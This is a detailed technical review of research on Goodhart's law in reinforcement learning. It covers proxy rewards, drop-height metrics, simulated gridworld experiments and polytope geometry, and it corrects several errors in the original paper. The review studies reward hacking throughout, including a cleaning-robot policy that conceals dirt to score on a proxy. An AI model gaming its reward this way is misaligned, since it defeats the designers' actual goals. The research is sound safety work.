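| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The true score peaks near λ = 0.59 and ends at the lowest possible value. The proxy score rises throughout, with no visible sign of where the true score starts to fall.

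Large differences in proxy reward affect the agent's choices at lower pressure than small ones do. At α = 0.5, A is already 7.4 times as likely as B but only 1.2 times as likely as C. Up to that point the agent has mostly been giving up B, which is a real improvement. At higher pressure there is almost no B left to give up, and the agent moves from C to A for the sake of a proxy gain of 0.1. (In tasks with many steps, the turn comes from the shape of the set of available policies.)

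#### The scale of the proxy and the top of the curve

The position of the peak means little until we fix the scale of the proxy. Multiplying both α and every proxy reward by 10 changes no probabilities. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right amount of randomness is meaningless unless the reward scale is given. With proxy rewards of (10, 0, 9), the peak would come at a pressure of about 0.005, and the curve would seem to fall from the start. With (0.1, 0, 0.09), it would come at about 0.95. The values at the peak and at the two ends would stay the same.

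Normalising the proxy return settles its scale, but a researcher can still miss part of the fall by stopping short of full pressure. In their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues used 27 pressures, 7 evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.75 and 20 from 0.8 to 0.99. (The paper gives the pressures as −log x for these values of x, but −log x must be the regularisation strength and x the pressure.) Sampling densely at high pressure makes sense, since about nine-tenths of the fall in the three-action example comes above a pressure of 0.8. At 0.99, the score in that example is already below 0.0001.

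A pressure of 0.99 can have a much weaker effect in a long task than in a short one. Suppose the proxy rewards the one-state robot for working rather than waiting. If γ = 0.99 and returns must run from 0 to 1, each step of work can earn only 0.01. A pressure of 0.99 corresponds to α of about 0.01, so the robot is only e times as likely to work as to wait. It works about 73% of the time, which gives a proxy score of 0.73, well below the optimum of 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of work earns 0.1, and the robot works more than 99.9% of the time at the same pressure.

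A general bound from Pitis has the same dependence on γ. The proxy return under maximal causal entropy falls short of the best by at most α log n/(1 − γ), where n is the number of actions. With four actions and α = 0.01, that is about 0.03 at γ = 0.5 and 1.4 at γ = 0.99. The whole scale is only 1 wide, so the bound guarantees nothing at γ = 0.99. For far-sighted agents, it is therefore safer to calculate the final score from the proxy-optimal policy than from the policy at a pressure of 0.99.

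### Drop height

To reduce a curve to one number, Karwowski and colleagues use the normalised drop height, the peak score minus the final score:

drop height = max over λ of N(π_λ) − N(π₁),

where π_λ is the policy at pressure λ and π₁ is the policy at full pressure. In the three-action example it is 0.43 − 0 = 0.43. The drop height is never negative, and it is 0 when the curve ends at its highest point.

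In the 2023 preprint, Karwowski and colleagues subtract the peak from the final score, which makes every drop negative, but their results count a drop when the number is above 0. The results make sense only if a drop is positive. The version published in 2024 correctly subtracts the final score from the peak in the main text, but an appendix still has the order reversed.

The paper also says that the drop height is non-zero if and only if the true and proxy returns first rise together and then diverge. This is not quite right, because a curve that falls from the start peaks at zero pressure and also has a positive drop height. If the proxy is the negated true reward and random behaviour scores 0.5, the drop height is 0.5 although training never helped. This exception matters mainly for very bad proxies, at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the true reward. Still, anyone using drop height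 as evidence for Goodhart's law should check that the peak is higher than the start. In the three-action example, the score rises by only 0.06 before it falls by 0.43, so most of the drop is a loss of value that random choice would have had.

#### Four other scores for the curve

Karwowski and colleagues define four scores that are more elaborate in an appendix. Below, f(λ) is the true score of the policy trained on the proxy at pressure λ, f₀(λ) is the true score of a policy trained on the true reward at the same pressure, and λ\* is the pressure at which f peaks.

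| Score | How it combines the two sides of the peak |
|---|---|
| Simple integration | Area under f before λ\* times area under f after it |
| Weighted correlation–anticorrelation | Correlation of f with pressure before λ\*, times the correlation after it, times √(λ\*(1 − λ\*)) |
| Regression angle | Angle of a straight line fitted to f before λ\*, times the angle of one fitted after it |
| Relative weighted integration | Area between f and f₀ before λ\*, times the area between them after it |

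The paper reports that all five scores are highly correlated across 40,000 simulated environments, and it uses drop height because it is the simplest. The correlations cover only cases where the drop came at an optimisation pressure above 0.3, a limit meant to exclude adversarial examples. The correlations therefore show that the scores tend to agree on clear cases of rise and fall, but not that they agree on every curve.

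The formulas as printed also have problems. The correlation score replaces negative correlations with 0, but when a curve rises and then falls, the correlation after the peak is negative, so the score is 0 on the curves it should pick out. The regression score has the same fault if its plus signs mean, as usual, that negative numbers are replaced with 0. In relative weighted integration, the two weights are 1 − λ\* and 1/(1 − λ\*), which cancel. Karwowski and colleagues checked by eye that every score was high on curves with an obvious drop, so their code presumably differed from the printed formulas.

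Simple integration can give a smaller drop a higher score than a larger one, and no misprint explains this fault. Suppose a curve rises linearly from 0.5 to 0.9 at λ = 0.5 and then falls linearly to 0.6. The areas before and after the peak are 0.35 and 0.375, and their product is 0.131. If the curve falls only to 0.8, the second area is 0.425 and the product is 0.149.

Besides being simple, drop height has the advantage of depending only on the curve's height at two points, so it would be the same if pressure were 1/(1 + α) instead of e^(−α). The other four change when the horizontal axis is stretched.

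### The same final score with different drops

Drop height doesn't measure how good the final policy is. One curve might rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.6, while another might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and fall back to 0.6. Both final policies have a regret of 0.4, but the first curve has no drop and the second has a drop of 0.3.

The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

final regret = (1 − peak score) + drop height.

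The drop height is the part of the regret that the designer could have avoided by stopping at the best moment. The rest would remain wherever the designer stopped, because no policy along the curve is good enough to remove it. Here are the two curves beside the three-action example and two others:

| Curve | Start | Peak | Final score | Drop height | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
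| Rise, then partial fall | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Three actions | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Perfect peak, then fall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Fall from a poor start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The second row matters more than the first for deciding when to stop training, because training reaches a policy that scores 0.9 and full optimisation then ends with a worse one. In the first row, stopping early would only lower the score, and the remedy is a better proxy.

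The final score is the number to use when judging whether training on the proxy drives the agent towards the worst case, because drop height can mislead. The third and fourth rows have the same drop, but one run ends at the very bottom and the other ends above the middle. The last row has the smallest drop of the four curves that fall, yet it ends almost at the bottom. A large drop does limit how high the final score can be, because the peak cannot exceed 1. After a drop of 0.9, for example, the final score is at most 0.1. But a run with a small drop can still end at the bottom.

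When several policies are equally good by the proxy, the final score depends on how the agent chooses among them. If the proxy rated A and C at 1 each, an agent at full pressure would choose between them with equal probability and score 0.5. Always choosing A would do just as well on the proxy but score 0, while always choosing C would score 1. In such cases, reporting the lowest and highest true scores among the proxy-optimal policies is more informative.

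Drop height depends on how the designer lists the actions, because the list affects every partly random policy, but the final score does not when there is only one proxy-optimal policy. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. Similarly, listing action C twice in the three-action example raises the random policy's score from 0.37 to 0.53 and the peak from 0.43 to 0.60. At full pressure the agent still chooses A and scores 0, so the drop height also rises from 0.43 to 0.60, even though the agent's options are the same.

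## How large the drops are in small simulated environments

Karwowski and colleagues calculated the drop height, the true return lost between a curve's peak and its end, for 30,400 curves in environments small enough to solve by value iteration. The true return fell on 19.3% of the curves. Most of the falls were probably small, and how often they occurred and how large they were depend on how the experimenters sampled the rewards.

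### The environments and their rewards

The experiment used four kinds of environment. In the gridworld, an agent on a square grid can move up, down, left or right, or wait, and the episode ends in the upper-left or lower-right corner. The cliff environment is a grid with a cliff along the bottom row. The agent tries to reach the lower-right corner, and any move next to the cliff carries a 50% risk of slipping over the edge. In the random environments, the probabilities of the next state after each action are random, and two states end the episode. In the tree, the agent starts at the root and each of two actions leads to a different branch. Half the leaves end the episode and the rest send the agent back to the root.

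| Environment | Sizes listed | Reward scheme | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 2 to 14 cells a side | Terminal | 5,200 |
| Gridworld | 2 to 14 cells a side | Path | 5,200 |
| Cliff | 2 to 9 cells a side | Cliff | 5,200 |
| Random | 2, 4, 8, … 512 states; 2 to 4 actions | Terminal | 10,640 |
| Tree | Depth 2 to 9 | Terminal | 3,840 |

The reward depends only on the state the agent moves into. Under the terminal scheme, each state that ends the episode gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and every other state gets one between −1 and 0. The cliff scheme is similar, but falling can give a reward as low as −5. The path scheme picks a random route from the upper-left to the lower-right corner and gives its cells a reward of 0, while cells off the route still get negative rewards. Each random reward is drawn uniformly from its interval.

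Karwowski and colleagues combined each environment with four discount factors (0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) and five levels of sparsity, setting a random 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the reward's values to zero. They used both methods of making the agent partly random, maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality.

The curve counts come from a later analysis of the same data and total 30,080, excluding 320 curves spoiled by numerical problems. With ten proxies for each combination, every listed size should account for 4 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 400 curves. The gridworld count matches this, but the cliff and tree counts don't match the 3,200 curves expected from eight cliff sizes and the 6,400 expected from sixteen tree settings. The experiment apparently included more cliffs and fewer trees than the published description lists.

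### Ten proxies from two random rewards

Each run begins with two reward functions drawn from the same scheme. One is the true reward, R0. The other, R′, serves only to make proxies, by linear interpolation:

R1 = (1 − t) · R0 + t · R′, with t between 0 and 1.

Ten values of t give ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. If R0 and R′ are perpendicular and equally long after projection, the tangent of the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward is t/(1 − t). The angle is 14 degrees at t = 0.2, 45 degrees at t = 0.5 and 76 degrees at t = 0.8.

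Random vectors with many entries are usually nearly perpendicular if their entries are positive as often as negative. Karwowski and colleagues expected this of R0 and R′, but under the terminal scheme almost every entry lies between −1 and 0. The product of two independent entries averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3, so the cosine of the angle before projection is about 3/4 and the angle is about 41 degrees. Setting half the entries of each reward to zero independently widens it to about 68 degrees. Projection should widen it further, because much of what the two rewards share is a constant penalty per step, which affects the ranking of policies only if the agent can influence when the episode ends. Still, even the most distant proxy rewards finishing and penalizes delay, as the true reward does.

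Dividing the interpolated proxy by 1 − t gives R0 + (t/(1 − t)) · R′, so R′ enters the proxy just as the entropy bonus enters the regularised reward. More entropy regularisation never raises the return being optimised, and by the same argument, the true return at full pressure never rises within a run as t increases. The drop height can still shrink, because the peak may fall as well.

### One curve in five

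In their introduction, Karwowski and colleagues write that Goodhart effects occur "with high probability", but four in five curves showed no drop. Their later description, "common (albeit not universal)", fits the result better.

The 19.3% is an average over a grid of settings the experimenters chose, and more than a third of the curves come from random environments. It also depends on the ten values of t, which Karwowski and colleagues don't list. If one of those values was 0, a tenth of the proxies were identical to the true reward, and the rate among the rest was about 21%. The curves are not independent, because ten proxies share each pair of rewards. There were therefore at most 3,040 pairs, or half as many if both training methods used the same ones.

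Some of the 5,900 drops may not follow a rise, since a curve that falls from the start also counts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a classification by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who studied optimising a model's outputs at the time of use. Their possible curves include steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. Curves that fall from the start were probably rare in this experiment, because almost all interpolated proxies should lie within 90 degrees of the true reward.

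### How far the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues don't give the average drop in the main experiment, but they report that the drops above zero roughly follow an exponential distribution. Small drops are the most common, and the frequency falls by the same factor with each equal increase in size.

In the follow-up experiments, straight lines fitted to the results give an average drop of no more than about 0.03, or 3% of the range between the worst and best true return. In several of these experiments it was nearer 0.01. These averages presumably include the curves that never fell. If a fifth of the curves fell, as in the main experiment, the average drop among those was five times as large, or between about 0.05 and 0.15.

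A few drops were much larger. When Karwowski and colleagues tried stopping early on the same curves, the true return rose by up to 62% in the gridworlds with free paths, 49% in the trees and 14% in the cliffs. If these are percentages of the range, at least one curve fell by 0.62 or more from its peak, since no stopping point can be better than the peak.

These clues are fairly consistent with each other. Among 5,900 draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.07, the largest would typically be about 0.65. Under that distribution, about a quarter of the falls would exceed a tenth of the range, or roughly one curve in twenty across the whole experiment. Fewer than one fall in a thousand would exceed half the range. This is only a rough reconstruction, but it suggests that large falls are much rarer than "one in five" might imply.

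#### Could the small drops be numerical noise?

The experiment counts any drop above zero, however small. Value iteration is approximate, and Karwowski and colleagues stopped it once the estimates changed by less than 0.001 between rounds. By a standard bound, the remaining error in a state's value is at most 0.001 · γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.001 at γ = 0.5, 0.009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.099 at γ = 0.99. If the algorithm ran on normalised rewards, the last figure is about a tenth of the whole scale.

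The actual effect on the curves is probably much smaller. Often most of the error is the same in every state, and that part doesn't change which action looks best. A curve that is still rising steeply at the highest pressure is also unlikely to show a false drop. False drops are more likely in curves that level off early, because random variation can leave an earlier point slightly above the last one.

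The exponential shape suggests that most of the drops are real. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.07, only about 1% of the positive drops would be smaller than 0.001 and about 13% smaller than 0.01. However, tiny false drops would all fall in the first bar of a histogram, where a rough fit could hide them. Reporting the share of curves that fell by more than 0.01 would have settled whether most of the drops are real.

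The experiment may also have undercounted drops. The pressures stop at 0.99, where an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can still be far from the proxy optimum. If the final scores come from that point, the experiment missed some drops and recorded others before they reached their full size. The true frequency could therefore be higher or lower than 19.3%.

### What goes with a larger drop

Many settings vary at once in the main experiment, so Karwowski and colleagues ran further experiments to study them one at a time. They started with a random environment with 8 to 64 states, 2 to 16 actions, 1 to 4 terminal states and a discount factor of 0.9. They then varied one property, drew new rewards and proxies, and fitted a straight line to the drop heights. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (exactly).

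| Property | r | Average drop on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Projected angle | 0.29 | 0.011 at 45 degrees, 0.030 at 90 degrees |
| Sparsity | −0.09 | 0.009 at 0, 0.002 at 1 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.003 at 0, 0.010 at 1 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.008 with 2, 0.007 with 16 |
| Randomness of transitions | 0.03 | 0.017 at zero, rising by 0.77 per unit of entropy |
| Number of states | −0.01 | 0.028 with 8, 0.025 with 64 |

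(The figures for the angle assume that they measured it in radians.)

The angle between the proxy and the true reward matters most, but it explains only about 8% of the variation in drop height (the square of 0.29). Two proxies at the same angle from the true reward can therefore cause very different drops. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical result that fits this, for training by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy in small steps. Reward errors that change the ranking of policies can be harmless or even helpful, while errors that preserve the ranking can slow training down. The fitted line can't be right for very small angles, since it predicts negative drops below about 19 degrees.

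The true return also tends to peak at a higher optimisation pressure when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller (r = −0.34). On the fitted line, the peak comes at a pressure of 0.99 for proxies very close to the true reward and at 0.83 for those at 90 degrees, so on average it comes late in every case.

Although r is small for the discount factor, the average drop triples as the agent goes from caring only about the next reward to caring about the distant future. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that short-sighted agents suffer less from Goodhart effects. The difference may be even larger than it looks, because a pressure of 0.99 amounts to weaker optimization for far-sighted agents.

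#### Where the wording and the numbers disagree

Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions "suprisingly significant" (their spelling). It is statistically significant in their analysis, but tiny. Each extra action lowers the average drop by 0.00011, so going from 2 actions to 16 lowers it by about 0.0015. A reader might expect from their wording that more actions would go with larger drops, not smaller ones.

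They also write that determinism, which they measured by the entropy of the transition probabilities, doesn't seem to matter. Yet the fitted slope is positive, with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time if there were no real relation. We can't conclude much either way from this experiment, because the entropy hardly varied. Dividing r by the slope shows that the spread of the entropy values was only about 4% of the spread of the drop heights. A fair test would have compared fully predictable environments with very noisy ones.

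Sparser rewards probably go with smaller drops, but the definition of sparsity is unclear. In the main experiment, sparsity is the share of values set to zero. The follow-up experiments have a standard sparsity of 1, which would leave no reward under that definition, so they probably use another convention. If 1 means that every value was kept, and the sparsity graph uses the same convention, then sparser rewards give larger drops. However, the fitted lines favour the original definition for the graph. Under that definition, the sparsity line gives an average drop of 0.009 when no values are set to zero and 0.002 when all are. The first figure is close to the 0.008 to 0.010 in the experiments on actions and the discount factor.

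The experiments also disagree at their common starting point, where they should all give the same average drop. The line for the number of states gives a drop of 0.027 at 36 states, while the line for the number of actions gives 0.008 at 9 actions. Since 36 states and 9 actions are the midpoints of the same standard ranges, some setting that Karwowski and colleagues don't mention must have differed. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

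The p-values are also too low. The published sample size is 1,000, but most of the p-values match a sample of about 10,000, presumably 1,000 runs with ten proxies each. Proxies from the same run share an environment and a pair of rewards, so they are not independent. In the worst case, where ten proxies from a run provide no more information than one, the p-value would be about 0.06 for the number of actions and about 0.3 for determinism. The effects of sparsity, the discount factor and the angle would remain significant, the discount factor's narrowly and the angle's by a wide margin.

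#### The number of states

The drop height did not change significantly with the number of states, either in the standard range or in a second experiment with larger environments. In the second experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 1,000 extra states on the average drop was −0.008 to +0.002. Karwowski and colleagues infer that Goodhart effects won't disappear as environments become more realistic.

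That is reasonable for random environments, but their actions differ less as the environments grow. When every action can lead to every state with random probabilities, the expected reward of each action averages over hundreds of states, so all the actions have much the same expected reward. This narrows the range between the worst and best true return, and dividing by that range hides how small it is. Larger realistic environments usually give an agent more ways to affect the outcome, including more ways to exploit a proxy, and adding states to a random environment doesn't reproduce this.

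### Random rewards and designed rewards

The main objection to the experiment is that nobody designs a reward by drawing random numbers. One commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary, who had not yet read the paper, called uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". The commenter argued that Goodhart effects look general in the geometric picture because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) supports the point about perpendicular vectors, since almost all reward functions are roughly perpendicular to each other by its measure of distance between rewards. If the experiment had compared only such pairs, it would have tested what happens when an agent optimises something unrelated to the designer's goal.

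Interpolation addresses this part of the objection because it gives most of the proxies a substantial share of the true reward, and the ten proxies in a run cover a range of distances from it. The rewards also share signs, so even the most distant proxies are less arbitrary than the commenter supposed.

But interpolation changes only the size of the error. Every proxy is still the true reward plus random noise spread evenly over the states, whereas designed rewards tend to go wrong in particular places. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. In its example, a designer who considers only places without lava has no reason to mention lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in those places, and lead to different behaviour only when the robot meets lava.

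Another commenter made a similar point, saying that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, the option that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. In the commenter's examples, the proxy fails completely in a new situation, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that many cases of Goodhart's law involve rewards that look close only in the situations that usually arise, and conceded that a uniform distribution over states and actions is probably far from any found in practice.

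Designers also select their rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars said they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight had started with a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. This process removes proxies that visibly fail during development but keeps those whose failures haven't shown up yet. A random sample of proxies has no such filter, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often designed rewards fail. It isn't obvious whether the real figure is higher or lower.

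#### Errors in the wrong place

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) built deliberately bad proxies for three small random environments. In each, it chose a policy with a true return in the bottom quarter, found the three transitions that policy used most, and added a bonus to them until the proxy-optimal policy was in the bottom quarter too. The resulting policies ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. These figures are not normalised scores, because a percentile gives a policy's rank rather than its position between the worst and best return. They do show that an error on just three transitions can do serious harm, even in a small random environment, if a poor policy uses those transitions often.

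*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a more natural example. It compares two hand-written policies for a cleaning robot, one that carries dirt to a bin and one that only conceals the dirt it is standing on. Over 20 random layouts, the honest policy averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward, while the cheating policy averaged 24.0 and 0. Neither policy was trained, so the results don't provide a curve or a drop height. But if the true reward can't be negative, an optimiser with even a slight preference for the higher proxy score would end up with the lowest possible true reward.

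The uniform distribution also excludes extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a related result for penalising Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. With heavy tails, some policy always has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. Neither effect can appear in the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, because the error in each state's reward is at most 1, or at most 5 on the cliff.

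#### Between random and designed

One could keep the random draws but apply them to meaningful features. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) did this for Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The researchers generated 128 rewards by drawing random weights for the distance to the target, the size of the arm's movements and a signal for reaching the target. The last weight could be negative, so some rewards penalised success. They trained a policy on each reward and scored it by the original reward. The experiment was meant to test a measure of distance between rewards, but the same design would also test Goodhart's law, with more realistic errors, if the true return were recorded at several levels of optimisation pressure.

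As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the 30,400-curve experiment, although it would take fairly little compute. The original large-scale experiments took about 100 hours on a 64-core machine and another 100 hours on an 8-core one. Later work has mostly moved to language models. Aouad and colleagues cite the geometric explanation, but their proxies are reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The errors in these proxies come from limited data and limited models rather than random draws. Their formula for the gain from optimisation fits the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%), but it doesn't describe how often the true return falls.

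The small average drops are compatible with the much more pessimistic theorem of Marklund and colleagues, because that theorem concerns proxies with too little information about the true reward. The proxy in the interpolation experiment contains a great deal of information. It gives a separate number for each of at most 512 states, and at every t below 1 each number includes part of that state's true reward.

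## Why the true return turns down and when it reaches the worst case

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true return geometrically. Every policy is a point in a many-dimensional solid, and each reward function is a direction across it. Training on the proxy moves the agent's point in the proxy's direction until it meets the surface, where it has to turn and follow the surface. If the true return rises at first, it can start to fall only at a turn. The same geometry determines when training ends at the policy with the worst true return, although Karwowski and colleagues don't extend their explanation to that case.

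### The polytope of occupancy measures

The points of the solid are the occupancy measures of all policies. Two kinds of condition define it: the flow equation for each state, which also defines the projection matrix M, and the requirement that no entry be negative. Any list of numbers that meets both conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover the policy, divide each η(s, a) by the total for its state. (The formula in the paper also multiplies by 1 − γ. This must be a slip, because the probabilities in each state would then add up to 1 − γ instead of 1.)

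Each state's equation removes one dimension, so with |S| states and |A| actions the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. One state with three actions gives a triangle, two states with two actions give a quadrilateral, and 32 states with 4 actions give a 96-dimensional polytope.

Inside the polytope, the agent takes every action in every state at least occasionally. Training reaches a face on the boundary when the agent stops taking some action in some state, so it can gain nothing more by taking that action less often.

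### Steepest ascent

Steepest ascent moves the point in the available direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, projected to remove the part that cannot affect how policies rank. (All reward directions below are projected this way.) At a face, the path cannot follow the part of this direction that points out of the polytope, so it follows the rest. The path may turn many times before it reaches a corner where no available direction raises the proxy return.

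Proposition 3 in the paper states that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one straight segment to the next. Suppose, for contradiction, that the second of two consecutive segments gained faster than the first. Because the polytope is convex, the straight line from the start of the first segment to the end of the second lies inside it. This line gains as much proxy return as the two segments together, over the same distance or less. It therefore gains faster than the first segment, which contradicts the first segment being the steepest direction.

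The path starts out parallel to the proxy reward, and the angle between them never shrinks, so once the path turns to follow the surface, it cannot return to the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path, because it resembles gradient-based optimisation, but they don't prove this. Their experiments approximated the path with partly random policies, since computing it exactly is infeasible in large environments. The approximation rounds off the turns. In the earlier example with three actions, where full optimisation leads to the worst action, steepest ascent from random choice turns sharply at a true score of 0.47, while the partly random policies peak at 0.43. Both paths end at 0. If only one policy is optimal for the proxy, the final score doesn't depend on the path.

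### When a turn lowers the true return

Let θ be the angle between the true and proxy rewards. On the first segment, the true return changes at a rate proportional to cos θ, so it rises if θ is less than 90 degrees. This holds only if the starting policy is inside the polytope. An agent that starts with zero probability of taking some action can lose true return from the first step. In the three-action example, this happens if the agent starts by choosing A or C with equal probability and never takes B.

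When the path meets its first face, let n be the direction that points straight out of the polytope there, with length 1. Write a for the angle between the true reward and n, and b for the angle between the proxy and n. Removing the blocked part of the proxy leaves R1 − (R1 · n)n. If both rewards have length 1, the true return changes along this new direction at a rate with the same sign as

R0 · R1 − (R0 · n)(R1 · n) = cos θ − cos a · cos b.

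The true return therefore falls after the turn exactly when cos θ is less than cos a · cos b.

Karwowski and colleagues give a simpler condition, that θ is larger than b. This is necessary because cos a is at most 1, so a fall requires cos θ to be less than cos b. But it isn't sufficient, as the two-state example below shows. In two dimensions, the exact condition is that n lies between the true reward and the proxy. The surface then deflects the path to one side while the true reward points to the other.

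Proposition 3 also limits how early the true return can fall. If the path has turned away from the proxy by an angle β, its angle to the true reward is at most β + θ, so the true return cannot fall until β + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The path must turn by more than 70 degrees if the proxy is 20 degrees from the true reward, but a turn of just over 20 degrees can be enough if the proxy is 70 degrees away. This explains why closer proxies tend to produce later and smaller falls. Karwowski and colleagues base their proposed early-stopping rule on the same bound.

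Because β never shrinks, the protection doesn't return once it is lost. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that a fall in true return becomes more likely as optimisation continues. But the proposition shows only that a fall can no longer be ruled out, since the path may still be turning towards the true reward.

In two dimensions, the true return never recovers once it starts to fall, because the path always turns the same way around the boundary. In three or more dimensions, it can recover if the path turns far enough towards the true reward. For example, suppose the path crosses a face at an angle of 100 degrees to the true reward, so the true return is falling. If the path then meets an edge that turns it 80 degrees towards the true reward, the angle shrinks to 20 degrees and the true return rises again.

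### The two-state example

The paper illustrates all this with an environment that has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state. It has a true reward, R0, and two proxies, R1 and R2.

| State and action | R0 (true) | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| State 0, action 1 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| State 1, action 0 | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
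| State 1, action 1 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

The table shows that R1 is closer to the true reward, R0, than R2 is, although the text says the opposite. Apart from rounding, every entry of R1 is the average of the corresponding entries in R0 and R2. Projection preserves midpoints, so R1 is closer whatever the transition probabilities are. The correction matters because the true return falls only under R2. If R2 were the closer proxy, that fall would contradict the paper's explanation.

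To calculate the path, we need to assign the eight probabilities in the paper's transition diagram to particular actions. We assume that in state 0, action 0 stays put with probability 0.9 and action 1 moves to state 1 with probability 0.9, and that in state 1, action 0 returns to state 0 with probability 0.5 and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. This assignment reproduces the reported pattern, in which the true return falls under R2 but not under R1. The projected angle from the true reward is then 15 degrees for R1 and 39 degrees for R2.

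The polytope has four corners, one for each deterministic policy:

| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | True return | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.24 | 3.67 | 3.11 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 2.24 | 2.93 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0 |

All three reward functions are much higher for action 0 than for action 1 in state 1, but they differ in state 0. The best policy for the true reward leaves state 0 quickly to spend more time where the reward is high. R2 gives almost twice as much reward for staying in state 0 as for leaving, so its best policy stays there most of the time.

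A policy that chooses actions at random has a true score of 0.36. Steepest ascent on R2 first makes the agent take action 1 in state 1 less often, which also raises the true score, to 0.69. At that point the agent never takes this action, so the path has reached an edge of the polytope. The only way left to raise the proxy return is to stay in state 0 more often. The path then follows the edge, and the true score falls to 0.39, a drop height of 0.30.

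Under R1, the path reaches the same edge but turns the other way, towards leaving state 0, and the true score rises to 1. The outward direction n at this edge lies between the true reward, 31 degrees away, and R2, 8 degrees away. R1 is on the same side of n as the true reward.

A proxy four-fifths of the way from R0 to R2 is about 28 degrees from the true reward and only 3 degrees from n, so it meets the paper's simpler condition for a fall. But it is still on the same side of n as the true reward, and training on it leads to the best policy. About 85% of the way to R2, the proxy-optimal policy jumps from one corner to another, which drops the final score from 1 to 0.39.

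### When the endpoint is the worst policy

Although R2 caused a large fall, the agent still ended slightly above random choice. The agent would end at the worst possible true return only if the proxy-optimal corner also had the lowest true return. If several policies are optimal for the proxy, one of them scores 0 exactly when some corner maximises the proxy return and minimises the true return. The following condition for when this can happen is derived here from the geometry, not taken from the paper.

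A policy's true and proxy returns depend only on how far its point lies in the directions of the two rewards, so we can project the polytope onto the plane that contains both directions. The projection is a polygon, and it preserves both returns apart from a constant added to each.

Now stand at the corner of the polygon that is best for the proxy, and call its interior angle ψ. Every other policy lies within this angle. Because the corner maximises the proxy return, no move into the polygon can raise that return, so every such move must lie in the half-plane facing away from R1. If the corner also minimises the true return, no move can lower that return, so every move must lie in the half-plane facing towards R0. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge, and the angle of the wedge is exactly θ. The corner has to fit inside it, so

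ψ ≤ θ.

Training on a proxy can end at the worst policy only if the interior angle at that policy's corner is no larger than the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

In the three-action example, the polytope is already flat. It is an equilateral triangle with 60-degree corners. The rewards are 70 degrees apart, slightly more than the angle of the corner at action A, so A can have both the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward, and in this example it does. With three actions and a single choice, a proxy less than 60 degrees from the true reward could never lead to the worst action.

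The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the wedge must also point in the right direction. If the proxy stays the same but the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, the proxy and true rewards are 85 degrees apart, further than before. But A is the best action under both, so the final score is 1.

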